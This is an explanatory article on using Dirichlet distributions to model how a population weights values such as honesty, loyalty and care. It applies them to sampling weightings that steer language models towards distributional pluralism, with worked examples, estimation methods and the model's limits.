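# Dirichlet distributions as models of how a population weights its values, and their use in steering language models

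## Why people who share values give different answers

Two people can hold the same values and agree on every fact, yet reach opposite conclusions because they weight those values differently. A person's weighting is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, each measuring how much one value counts for that person. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard statistical model of how these weightings vary across a population. Researchers have begun to draw weightings from it and give them to language models so that the models' answers vary roughly as people's do.

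Suppose Tom is late for work for the third time this month, and he asks a colleague to tell their manager that he is already in the building. He has a newborn at home, and another late mark will cost him his bonus. Three values bear on whether to tell the lie: honesty, loyalty to a colleague, and care for someone who is having a hard time. Two colleagues, Ana and Ben, give the lie the same score on each value, from −1 to 1, and differ only in how much weight they give each value.

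| Value | Score of the lie | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Loyalty | +0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Care | +0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **−0.26** | **+0.15** |

The weighted sum multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. For Ana that is (0.6 × −0.8) + (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.5) = −0.26, so she refuses. Ben's total is positive, so he covers for Tom, although he gives honesty and care equal weight. Real colleagues might also disagree about the scores. For example, Ana may think the lie does Tom no good in the long run. A description based only on weightings leaves out such disagreements.

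Mathematicians call the set of all possible weightings the simplex. With three values, it is a triangle. Each corner represents a person who cares about only one value, and the centre represents someone who weighs all three equally. For Tom's lie, the weighted sum of the scores is zero along a straight line that separates people who refuse from people who agree. Anyone who gives honesty a weight above about 0.43 refuses, and anyone who gives it less than about 0.38 agrees. Between those weights, the answer depends on how the person divides the remaining weight between loyalty and care.

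People easily confuse a person's weighting, the population's mean weighting and the spread around that mean. A person's weighting, *w*, is a point in the triangle. The mean weighting, *m*, is also a point, but it may not be anyone's actual weighting. The spread is how far people's weightings lie from *m*, and no single point can express it. In an office where everyone has the weighting (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), the lie scores −0.055 and everyone refuses. In a second office, half the staff weigh things like Ana and half like Ben. The mean weighting and average score are the same as in the first office, but half the staff would cover for Tom. Someone who knew only *m* would predict unanimous refusal in both offices.

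This arithmetic relies on the contested assumption that values trade off against each other at some rate. In *Position*, a roadmap for building AI systems that serve people with differing values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) list weighted sums among the ways to combine objectives. They also concede that many philosophers who believe in plural values think these values are incommensurable, meaning that no such rate exists. This dispute applies to every method that gives a model a weighting of values.

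### Why a language model repeats itself

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. If a user asks the model Tom's question a hundred times, all hundred answers come from the same distribution. The procedure does not switch from one person to another, such as from Ana to Ben, between runs. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), which compared a model's ratings of sentences with people's, describes the variation across runs as "noise around a single fixed judgment", whereas variation across people reflects real differences between them.

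The noise in a model's answers to moral questions can be very small. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked each model for a verdict 15 times on each of 200 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. They measured the disagreement between runs on a scale from 0 (the same verdict every time) to 1 (an even spread over five verdicts). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055 and DeepSeek V3 0.157. These are older models, and the low sampling setting favoured repetition. Across the full set of dilemmas, retelling the same story from a different point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, but changes caused by narration don't represent differences in people's values.

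Much of the sameness comes from post-training. A model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of human writing, in which people like Ana and people like Ben both appear. Developers then train it further on sample answers and human preferences, so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Often a reward model, which scores how good a response is, stands in for the human raters. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, show what the standard objective does to the less favoured view. At its optimum, the probability of a response *y* is proportional to

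π_base(*y*) × exp(β *r*(*y*)),

where π_base is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward, and a larger β means a looser tie to the original model. Suppose every response on one side of a question earns at least Δ more reward than every response on the other. The odds in favour of the first side then grow by a factor of at least exp(βΔ). If the original model split evenly over Tom's request and refusal earned 0.5 more reward, a β of 10 would multiply the odds by about 148, and the model would refuse more than 99 times in 100. A slight majority among the raters can be enough to create a gap of this kind.

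### The evidence for narrowing

The 2024 roadmap proposed the narrowing as a hypothesis and gave early measurements. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with people's, before and after post-training, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons; the exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire.

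Taylor Sorensen's doctoral thesis, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), concludes that current instruction tuning (post-training for following instructions) makes models harder to steer towards subjective judgments, concentrates their output on a few answers when many would be valid, and lowers distributional alignment, the match between the spread of a model's answers and a population's. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a paper on which the thesis draws, tested three model families on seven datasets, most of them records of how people answered. Divergence from the target was higher after instruction tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons; the exception was a synthetic task about draws from an urn. The tuned models also got worse at learning a particular person's or source's pattern from examples, with accuracy falling significantly in 35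 of 76 comparisons and rising in 7. The models were fairly small, at 8 to 14 billion parameters. The untuned models are not a ready replacement, because without examples to copy they gave valid outputs less than a fifth of the time.

A larger model shows the same drop after the first stage of instruction tuning. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey and had them predict each respondent's answers. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the human ones. Before post-training, the ratio for Llama 3.1 70B was 1.22, so its predictions were somewhat too varied. After the first stage of instruction tuning, the ratio was 0.59, and accuracy had risen by only 0.9 points. Further training on survey data produced the most accurate model in the comparison, but its predictions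 had half the human spread overall and 11% of it for Nigeria.

Some loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers also add variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones in the Olmo 3 models, using tasks with checkable answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than a tenth of the lost diversity on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions. Nobody can make the same separation for moral questions, because they have no answer key. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, variety of meaning fell by 78% in the models trained to reason step by step. Those models still contradicted themselves from one sample to the next, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions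 were real differences of stance or incoherence.

A model that favours one viewpoint by default may still be able to answer from another on request. Dierking and colleagues separated default leaning from steerability by deliberately training models towards one side of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. The models' default answers soon favoured the trained side. With more training, the models also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, and on most of the questions where they failed to do so, they also failed to recognise which answer that side called for. A little extra training on recognition raised the Llama model's steerability from near zero to over 90% and left most of its default leaning in place. The training signal was far more one-sided than anything a commercial model receives. The result is mildly encouraging for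 sampled weightings, which need a steerable model but not a balanced default.

### What temperature changes

The usual control for variety is the sampling temperature, *T*, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its own distribution unchanged, so raising the temperature from 0 to 1 can reveal only the variety that remains after training. If refusal is favored 148 to 1 at a temperature of 1, it is still favored about 12 to 1 at a temperature of 2. Two synonyms with nearly equal probabilities, however, both appear often at ordinary temperatures. Raising the temperature therefore varies the wording long before it changes the verdict, and a temperature high enough to change the verdict also produces stray tokens in every sentence.

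Ziaei found that raising the survey-trained model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of its predictions and moved the spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. She did not test higher temperatures. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) ran some models at up to 2.0 and found that format and length changed most, while the numerical ratings stayed largely stable. The open models could not run that high because more than 70% of their responses were already unusable at 1.5. Longer answers behave in a similar way. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) inferred value preferences from ten long responses per question at a temperature of 0.9, and the preferences agreed across samples, more closely after alignment than before.

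Findings on temperature are mixed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of models answering surveys in the role of demographic groups, found that higher temperatures increased variance and removed much of the collapse onto single answers, but produced somewhat fewer valid responses. How much a higher temperature helps depends on how lopsided the initial distribution was. Even where it helps, it varies the answers without regard to whose values would lead to them.

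### Three aims, and when to match a population

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. The 2024 roadmap distinguishes three aims within it, and Tom's request can illustrate each.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It would set out the case for covering for Tom and the case for refusing in one reply.
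- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully reflects a perspective that someone specifies. Told to put honesty first, it would advise refusal.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 40% of office workers would cover for Tom, about 40 of every 100 replies would say yes.

Sampling weightings uses steering to pursue the distributional aim. The model follows one sampled weighting for each answer, and together the answers should resemble those of the population.

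Matching the spread of a population's answers is useful when the population is what is being studied. Sorensen and colleagues mention agent-based simulations, trial runs of surveys and research on culture. A simulated town in which everyone answers like the average resident would be a poor simulation, because residents often disagree. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that no answer holds more than 60% in 56.8% of question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results. Someone simulating people must also decide whether to model what they approve of or what they do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that models without post-training predicted human choices better than post-trained models in 213 of 235 comparisons on multi-round games such as bargaining and persuasion, where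 people retaliate and bear grudges. In one-shot games, the post-trained models predicted better by about four to one.

A model can match a population well overall and still be badly wrong about particular groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still reproduces the overall 50% exactly.

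For a person who wants advice, matching is much harder to defend. A reply drawn from the population's spread may follow Ben's weighting when Ana is asking, and a view isn't right just because it is common. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the factual example that if 10% of people think the Earth is flat, a model that matched the population would confidently assert it in about a tenth of its conversations. The moral case is less clear-cut because no measurement settles how much loyalty should count against honesty. But a survey of weightings still records only what people hold, not whether they are justified in holding it, and somebody has to choose which people to survey.

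When matching is the aim, the variation has to enter before the model starts choosing words. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) suggests sampling a person's general features with high diversity and the specific ones with less, so that each simulated individual stays coherent. For weightings, that means drawing *w* first and then steering the model so that its answer reflects *w*. A developer can write the weighting into the prompt, as numbers or as a description of a person. A developer with access to the model's internals can instead add a steering vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A third option is to train the model by rewarding answers that fit whichever weighting it has received.

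## The Dirichlet distribution as a description of a population

Sampling a weighting for each answer requires a distribution that specifies how common each weighting is in the population. A Dirichlet distribution does this with one positive parameter, a_k, for each value. Suppose the parameters for honesty, loyalty and care in Tom's office are 5, 3 and 2. The average weights are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and colleagues' individual weights vary quite widely around those averages.

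### The density and its two settings

A continuous distribution gives no single point in the triangle a probability of its own. It has a density instead, which is high where people's weightings cluster and low where they are rare. Minka (2000), in *Estimating a Dirichlet distribution*, gives the density at a weighting *w* of K values as

p(w) = C × w_1^(a_1 − 1) × w_2^(a_2 − 1) × … × w_K^(a_K − 1),

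where C = Γ(a_1 + … + a_K) / [Γ(a_1) × … × Γ(a_K)].

The constant C makes the total probability equal 1. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions; for a whole number *n*, Γ(*n*) is (*n* − 1)!. With parameters (5, 3, 2), C is 9!/(4! × 2! × 1!) = 7,560, and the density is 7,560 times the fourth power of the honesty weight, times the square of the loyalty weight, times the care weight. The density is 7.8 at Ana's weighting of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and 2.9 at Ben's weighting of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Weightings close to Ana's are therefore about 2.7 times as common in this office as weightings close to Ben's.

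The parameters are easier to read after a change of notation, which Minka also gives. Let *s*, the total concentration, be their sum, and let the mean weighting *m* have entries m_k = a_k/*s*. Each parameter is then *s* × m_k, and the density becomes

p(w) = Γ(s) / [Γ(s m_1) × … × Γ(s m_K)] × w_1^(s m_1 − 1) × … × w_K^(s m_K − 1).

Nothing about the distribution has changed, but location and spread now have separate settings. For Tom's office *m* is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and *s* is 10. The variance of each weight is

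Var(w_k) = m_k (1 − m_k) / (s + 1).

The variance for honesty is 0.25/11, or 0.0227, so the standard deviation is 0.15. About nine colleagues in ten give honesty a weight between 0.25 and 0.75. The standard deviations for loyalty and care are 0.14 and 0.12.

The numerator, m_k(1 − m_k), is the largest variance a weight with mean m_k can have. A population reaches it only if everyone gives the value either all of their weight or none. So 1/(*s* + 1), here one eleventh, is the population's disagreement as a fraction of the greatest possible.

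Spread between people is different from how evenly one person divides their weight. To measure the latter, square the person's weights, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the effective number of values. It is 2.3 for Ana, 2.9 for Ben and 1 for someone who cares about honesty alone. Across a population, the average of a squared weight is its variance plus the square of its mean, and adding these up over all the values gives

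E[w_1² + … + w_K²] = (1 + s × (m_1² + … + m_K²)) / (s + 1).

The squared means of Tom's colleagues add up to 0.38, so the expected sum is 4.8/11 = 0.436, whose reciprocal is 2.29. The average of the colleagues' own effective numbers is slightly higher, because an average of reciprocals exceeds the reciprocal of the average. *DirMoE* (2026), a paper on dividing work among the specialised sub-networks of a language model, gives the same formula and proves that the expected sum falls steadily as *s* rises while *m* stays fixed. The expected sum falls from 1, where each person has a single value, towards the sum of the squared means, where everyone has the mean weighting.

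### Low, uniform and high parameters

The three offices below have the same mean weighting, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but different concentrations. The last column is the share of each distribution on Ben's side of the line between refusing and agreeing.

| *s* | Parameters | Standard deviation of honesty weight | Expected sum of squared weights | Reciprocal of that sum | Would cover for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
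| 1 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.45 | 44% |
| 10 | (5, 3, 2) | 0.15 | 0.44 | 2.29 | 29% |
| 100 | (50, 30, 20) | 0.05 | 0.39 | 2.59 | 4% |

The average score of the lie is −0.12 in all three. As *s* grows without limit, the share who would cover for Tom falls to zero, because everyone converges on a weighting that favours refusal. As *s* shrinks towards zero, the share approaches 50%, because half the staff come to care only about honesty and the other half only about loyalty or only about care, both of which favour the lie. About a third of the staff put more than 90% of their weight on one value when *s* is 1, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when *s* is 10.

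The shape of the density depends on whether each parameter is above or below 1, because the exponent on each weight is the parameter minus 1. When all the parameters exceed 1, the density has a single peak inside the triangle. For (5, 3, 2), the peak is at (0.57, 0.29, 0.14), somewhat closer to the honesty corner than the mean is. A parameter below 1 makes the density rise as that value's weight approaches zero. If care's parameter were lowered from 2 to 0.5, the distribution would describe an office where most people nearly ignore care and a few take it seriously. When all the parameters are below 1, weightings concentrate near the edges and corners.

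When every parameter equals 1, all the exponents are zero and the density is flat, so every region of the triangle has a probability proportional to its area. This setting suits a search for good compromises. Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization*, used it to weight competing goals, such as energy yield and smoothness, when designing laser pulses for nuclear fusion. They used it to get candidates from across the range of trade-offs, then kept the best one that met the physical constraints.

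A flat density is a strong assumption about people. It puts the average honesty weight at one third and implies that 65% of Tom's colleagues would cover for him. It also fixes how much people differ, at a level that depends on the number of values. The total concentration *s* is 3 with three values and 10 with ten values. In the ten-value case, the reciprocal of the expected sum of squared weights is 5.5. In papers that report one "alpha" for all the values, it is usually a single a_k, which must be multiplied by the number of values to get *s*. For ten values with equal average weights, an alpha of 1 and an *s* of 10 describe the same population.

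### Drawing a simulated colleague

Software usually samples from a Dirichlet by using gamma variables, which are random positive numbers with a skewed distribution. For each value, it draws an independent gamma variable with shape a_k, using the same scale throughout, and then divides each draw by the sum of all the draws. At a scale of 1, a gamma variable with shape 5 has a mean and variance of 5. It behaves like the total of five independent waiting times that average one minute each.

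Suppose the draws for honesty, loyalty and care are 4.2, 3.9 and 0.9. They add up to 9, so the weighting is (0.47, 0.43, 0.10). The lie scores −0.06, so this colleague refuses. If the next three draws are 3.1, 4.0 and 2.9, the weighting is (0.31, 0.40, 0.29), the score is +0.14 and the colleague agrees. Among a thousand colleagues drawn this way, roughly 290 would cover for Tom.

The recipe can also be read as a rough psychological story, in which each person feels some strength of attachment to every value and the weights are the shares of the total. Dividing by the total discards how strongly the person feels overall, so attachments of 5, 3 and 2 give the same weights as attachments of 50, 30 and 20. Eugene Lukacs proved in 1955 that gamma variables with a common scale are the only independent positive quantities whose shares are independent of their total. Taken literally, the story therefore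 implies that how much someone cares about morality overall is independent of how they divide their concern, which a survey that records only weights cannot test.

### Updating from what a person cites

Suppose one colleague explains ten decisions and cites one value for each: honesty twice, loyalty seven times and care once. Assume each citation is an independent draw, with probabilities equal to the colleague's weights. The probability of these counts is then proportional to the square of the honesty weight, times the seventh power of the loyalty weight, times the care weight. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the office's density, which consists of powers of the same three weights, so the exponents add. The updated distribution, or posterior, is another Dirichlet, with parameters (5 + 2, 3 + 7, 2 + 1) = (7, 10, 3).

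Its mean is (0.35, 0.50, 0.15), halfway between the office average of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the colleague's own citation shares of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), because the office's *s* of 10 carries as much weight as ten citations. With fewer citations, the estimate would stay closer to the office average. The estimated chance that this colleague would cover for Tom rises from 29% to about 75%.

In the office's distribution, the parameter sum *s* = 10 measures how much colleagues differ from one another, whereas the posterior's sum of 20 measures how uncertain an observer remains about one colleague. A researcher who confused the two might collect ten citations from each of a hundred colleagues and add all thousand to the original parameters. The sum would then be 1,010 and the standard deviation of the honesty weight about 0.016. The resulting distribution would give a precise estimate of the office average,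 but simulated colleagues sampled from it would be nearly identical to the average person.

Adding the counts is valid only if citations behave like independent draws. A colleague may mention loyalty seven times because all seven decisions involved friends, or because the same argument kept coming up. With numerical ratings, the result also depends on the scale. *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems* (Mohammadi, 2022) treats the points that a person divides among criteria as if they were counts. A colleague who splits 10 points as 2, 7 and 1 has a posterior honesty weight of 0.35. If the form offers 100 points and the colleague answers 20, 70 and 10, the posterior is (25, 73, 12) and the honesty weight drops to 0.23, because the longer scale counts as ten times the evidence even though the colleague has answered one question either way.

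### The Dirichlet-multinomial and topic models

Predicting the citations of a colleague nobody has observed means averaging over every weighting that colleague might have. The resulting distribution of counts is the Dirichlet-multinomial. As Minka shows, the probability of a particular sequence of *n* citations in which value k appears n_k times is

P = Γ(s) / Γ(s + n) × [Γ(a_1 + n_1)/Γ(a_1)] × … × [Γ(a_K + n_K)/Γ(a_K)].

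An urn gives the same probabilities and is easier to picture. It starts with 5 honesty balls, 3 loyalty balls and 2 care balls, and each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same kind. The chance of drawing honesty is 5/10 at first and 6/11 after one honesty draw. Ten honesty citations in a row have a probability of about 1 in 92, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the weighting is fixed at its mean. Long runs are more common under the urn because some colleagues do weight honesty heavily, and an early citation of honesty makes it more likely that the colleague is one of them.

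Under this scheme, named after George Pólya, the expected sum of squared weights is the probability that two citations from the same colleague are of the same value, here 0.436. For two citations from different colleagues, the probability is 0.38. The difference comes entirely from variation between people, and it shrinks toward zero as *s* grows and the counts approach an ordinary multinomial.

Repeated citations by one person are also weaker evidence about the office than the same number of citations from different people. Minka accounts for this by replacing the raw counts with damped counts when estimating *m*. With Tom's parameters, the colleague's seven citations of loyalty count as about four. As *s* approaches zero, the estimate depends only on whether each person ever mentioned a value, since someone with a single value would repeat it indefinitely.

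The best-known application of drawing a separate mixture for each member of a collection is in the analysis of text. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, proposed a model in which a document is a mixture of topics, and a topic is a probability distribution over words. The model generates a document as follows:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions from a Dirichlet.
2. For each word position, draw a topic according to those proportions.
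3. Draw a word from that topic's distribution over words.

In the corresponding model of an office, the documents are colleagues, the topics are values and the words are the colleagues' remarks. If a researcher can see which value produced each remark, the counts for each colleague follow a Dirichlet-multinomial. In a topic model the topics are hidden, and the researcher has to infer them from the words. Blei et al. say in a footnote that they make no claim about the topics beyond their usefulness for representing distributions over words. The same caution applies to "values" extracted from text in this way.

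They rejected two alternatives that correspond to other ways of describing a population. A clustering model assigns each document to exactly one topic, which is like assuming that each colleague has only one value. An earlier method, probabilistic latent semantic indexing, gives each document its own proportions but stores them as a list. The list grows with the number of documents, which encourages overfitting, and it offers no natural way to assign a probability to a new document. A researcher who has surveyed 500 colleagues could likewise keep all 500 weightings and sample from them. A Dirichlet distribution would summarize the weightings with three parameters and could generate simulated colleagues beyond those surveyed, but how realistic those colleagues are would depend on how well the distribution describes the population.

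Geneticists also moved from clusters to proportions. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* describes a model that divides each individual's ancestry among the ancestral populations instead of assigning the individual to one, with a Dirichlet prior on each individual's proportions.

### Estimating the concentration

When a survey measures weightings directly, the average weighting estimates *m*, and rearranging the variance formula gives *s*:

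s = m_k (1 − m_k) / Var(w_k) − 1.

This is the method of moments. An honesty weight with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0227 gives an *s* of 0.25/0.0227 − 1, or 10. The estimate is sensitive to the spread. A standard deviation of 0.10 would give 24, and one of 0.20 would give 5.25. Even if the weights of 100 colleagues were measured perfectly, sampling error would typically move the estimate by about 1.4 in either direction. Each value gives its own estimate of *s*, and Minka combines them with a formula from Gerd Ronning that averages the logarithms of the estimates from all the values but one.

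Maximum likelihood finds the parameters that make the observed weightings most probable, and it usually makes better use of the data than the method of moments. No formula gives these parameters directly, but the likelihood has a single peak, which Minka's iterative methods find quickly. These methods use the average logarithm of each weight, so they fail if even one respondent gives care a weight of exactly zero, whereas the method of moments still works.

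The formula underestimates *s* when it is applied to counts instead of measured weights. If every colleague supplies ten citations, their citation shares vary both because colleagues have different weightings and because ten draws are a noisy sample of any weighting. In Tom's office, the variance of the honesty share would be 0.0455, twice the variance of the underlying weights. The formula would then give an *s* of 4.5 instead of the true 10, and the researcher would conclude that colleagues disagree much more than they do. When everyone supplies *n* citations, the corrected value is *n* × ŝ / (*n* − 1 − ŝ), where ŝ is the naive estimate. Here that is 45/4.5 = 10. Minka uses the naive estimate only as a starting point, then fits the Dirichlet-multinomial to the counts.

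The same bias affects any questionnaire that people answer inconsistently. Unless the researcher models the inconsistency, it looks like disagreement between people and lowers *s*.

### A precedent in decision analysis

Decision analysts have long needed to combine the priorities of several judges, for example when a company's managers choose a supplier on price, quality and delivery. In the best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei introduced in 2015, each judge names the most and the least important criterion and then compares the others with those two on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose a colleague picks loyalty as the most important value and care as the least, then rates loyalty 2 against honesty and 6 against care, and honesty 3 against care. Weights of 0.3 for honesty, 0.6 for loyalty and 0.1 for care fit all three ratios exactly. Most real judgments don't fit any weighting exactly, so the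 original method looks for the one that makes the largest mismatch as small as possible.

For a group, the usual practice was to compute a weighting for every judge and average them. Mohammadi and Rezaei (2019), in *Bayesian best-worst method*, object that averaging throws away the dispersion among the judges and gives outliers too much influence. They replace it with a model that estimates the individual weightings and the group's weighting together. With *m* for the group's weighting, *s* for the concentration (they write w^agg and γ) and w^j for the weighting of judge j, its equations are:

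- ratings of the other criteria against the worst ~ multinomial(w^j)
- ratings of the best criterion against the others ~ multinomial(1/w^j), rescaled to sum to 1
- w^j ~ Dirichlet(s × m)
- s ~ gamma(a, b)
- m ~ Dirichlet(1, …, 1)

The third line is the population model of Tom's office, in which every judge's weighting is a draw from a Dirichlet centred on the group's. The gamma distribution in the next line represents uncertainty about *s* before any ratings are seen, and the last line gives the group's mean a flat prior. No formula solves the whole system, so Mohammadi and Rezaei estimate it by simulation.

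They tried the model on 50 students who had compared six criteria for choosing a mobile phone. The group weights were close to simple averages. Functionality, the most important criterion, received 0.238 compared with 0.247 from averaging, and the largest difference for any criterion was 0.015. The model also gave a confidence for each ranking, such as 0.71 that technical features matter more than basic requirements. This is confidence about the group's mean weighting, not the share of students who ranked the two criteria that way. With enough students, it could approach 1 even if individuals remained evenly split. The worked example gives no estimate of *s*, which would show how much the students differed.

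Treating ratings as counts is harder to defend than using a Dirichlet. If a judge rates the criteria 3, 6 and 1 against the worst, the first line of the model treats the ratings as ten separate votes. A judge who gives high ratings therefore appears to supply more evidence than one who gives low ratings. The choice of prior also matters when there are few judges. Mohammadi's later paper replaces the 1s in the last line with 1/*n* for *n* criteria and presents this prior, too, as uninformative. With six criteria, the change lowers the prior's total concentration from 6 to 1, which favours groups whose average priority lies almost entirely with one criterion.

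### Which reasons are claims about people

Luna Gutierrez and colleagues call the Dirichlet "a natural distribution over loss-weight vectors" because each draw is non-negative and sums to 1. This is convenient, but it is a weak reason to prefer the Dirichlet to other distributions, because any positive random numbers become a valid weighting when divided by their sum. Mohammadi also describes the logistic-normal distribution, which applies a normal distribution to the logarithms of the weights and allows more kinds of relation between them. The Dirichlet does make one small assumption about people, which is that nobody gives any value a weight of exactly zero. A colleague who gives care no weight is on the edge of the triangle, where a Dirichlet puts no probability, although low parameters can produce weights close to zero.

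A valid weighting also does not guarantee that the scores it multiplies are comparable. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues warn that sampling weights uniformly does not by itself remove mismatches in scale between objectives. If Tom's lie scored +6 for loyalty on a scale from −10 to 10, while honesty kept its scale from −1 to 1, loyalty would dominate Ana's decision even though she gives it a weight of only 0.2.

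Part of the appeal of having two readable settings is that a researcher can explain *m* as the average person and *s* as how alike people are, and can vary one while holding the other fixed. But using a single *s* for all the values assumes that, once the means are set, one number describes how much people differ on every value. Suppose that Tom's colleagues differ over honesty with a standard deviation of 0.15, while nearly everyone gives care about the same weight, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The honesty weights imply an *s* of about 10 and the care weights imply 63, so no Dirichlet with these means can reproduce both standard deviations. Comparing the estimates of *s* before averaging them is an easy way to catch this problem, which the average would hide.

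Merging values in a Dirichlet distribution adds their parameters and leaves *s* unchanged. If a researcher combines loyalty and care into "concern for others", the office's distribution becomes a Dirichlet with parameters (5, 5) and the same *s* of 10. *DirMoE* uses this property to choose a concentration. The combined weight of any group of sub-networks follows a beta distribution, which is a two-way Dirichlet, so a target variance for that weight determines *s*. For values, the property means that a fitted distribution stays consistent when a long list is shortened by merging. With four or more values, a researcher can also test the model by checking whether the variance of a combined weight implies the same *s* as the separate weights do.

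Choosing a flat distribution by default is not consistent in this way. Merging two values in the flat distribution (1, 1, 1) gives (1, 2), which is no longer flat. A researcher who had listed only "honesty" and "concern for others" and chosen a flat distribution would have used (1, 1). The average honesty weight for the same colleagues is therefore one third with the first list and one half with the second, only because the researcher divided up the values differently. Merging also requires a single score for the new value, but Tom's lie scored +0.6 on loyalty and +0.5 on care.

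Statisticians' main reason for using the Dirichlet has been that they can update it by adding observed counts to its parameters. Blei and colleagues describe it as "a convenient distribution on the simplex", and the properties they list, including its fit with multinomial counts, all make calculation easier. This advantage is smaller now that simulation is fast. For example, the Bayesian best-worst method has no closed-form answer even with a Dirichlet, so a computer fits the model by simulation and could fit other distributions in the same way.

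A deeper argument for the Dirichlet starts from prediction. If the order of a person's citations carries no information, however long the sequence, then a theorem of Bruno de Finetti implies that the citations behave as though someone had drawn a weighting from some distribution and then drawn each citation from that weighting. The theorem does not specify the distribution. In the 1920s the English philosopher W. E. Johnson added the condition that the predicted chance of citing a value next depends only on how often the person has cited it and on the total number of citations. With three or more values, only a Dirichlet, or the limiting case in which the weights are already known, satisfies this condition. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) reviews its history.

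Because of Johnson's condition, the Dirichlet distribution is a testable assumption about a population as well as a convenient way to calculate. When a colleague of Tom's cites loyalty once, the parameters change from (5, 3, 2) to (5, 4, 2). The chances of citing honesty or care next both fall by one eleventh, so their ratio stays at 5 to 2. In a real office, somebody who appeals to loyalty might well be more likely than average to appeal to care. A Dirichlet distribution can't represent this, whatever its parameters, because any two of its weights are negatively correlated.

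## What a Dirichlet cannot represent: linked values and separate camps

Pólya's urn explains why any two weights in a Dirichlet distribution are negatively correlated. The average of w_i × w_j is the probability that a colleague cites value i first and value j second. In the urn, the first draw is value i with probability m_i. An extra ball of that kind then goes in, so the second draw is value j with probability s m_j/(s + 1). Subtracting the product of the means gives the covariance:

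Cov(w_i, w_j) = m_i × s m_j/(s + 1) − m_i m_j = −m_i m_j/(s + 1).

The means and *s* are always positive, so every pair of weights has a negative covariance. For loyalty and care in Tom's office, it is −(0.3 × 0.2)/11, or −0.0055. Dividing by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of −0.33. Honesty has a correlation of −0.65 with loyalty and −0.50 with care. The correlation depends only on the means because the total concentration, *s*, cancels out, so a researcher cannot weaken it by choosing a different *s*.

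The gamma recipe also restricts the ratios between values. A colleague's split between loyalty and care depends only on the gamma draws for those two values, and it is independent of their total. The honesty weight depends only on that total and honesty's own draw, so it is also independent of the split. Colleagues who give honesty 0.8 therefore divide the remainder in the same way, on average, as colleagues who give it 0.2, with three parts for loyalty and two for care. In a real office, the colleagues who give honesty the most weight might well give more weight to care than to loyalty.

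With ten values, fully describing the means, variances and covariances takes 54 numbers: nine means, since the tenth follows from the rest, and 45 variances and covariances. A Dirichlet has ten parameters, equivalent to nine means and *s*, so once the means are set, only *s* can adjust the 45 variances and covariances.

### Values that rise together

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a theory in 1992 that predicts which values people tend to hold together. It distinguishes ten basic values, including security, conformity, self-direction and benevolence. Schwartz (2023) explains in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that acting on one value has consequences for other values. Keeping to custom and obeying rules both mean submitting to other people's expectations, so tradition is compatible with conformity. Pursuing personal success often gets in the way of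 helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. He arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. Security is near conformity and tradition, and roughly opposite self-direction and stimulation.

*Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) compares the circle of values to the continuum of colours. Dividing it into ten values is a convenience, and survey questions about neighbouring values often intermix. A Dirichlet cannot represent which values are neighbours. If conformity and self-direction have the same mean weight, security must have the same negative correlation with both, even though it neighbours only conformity on the circle.

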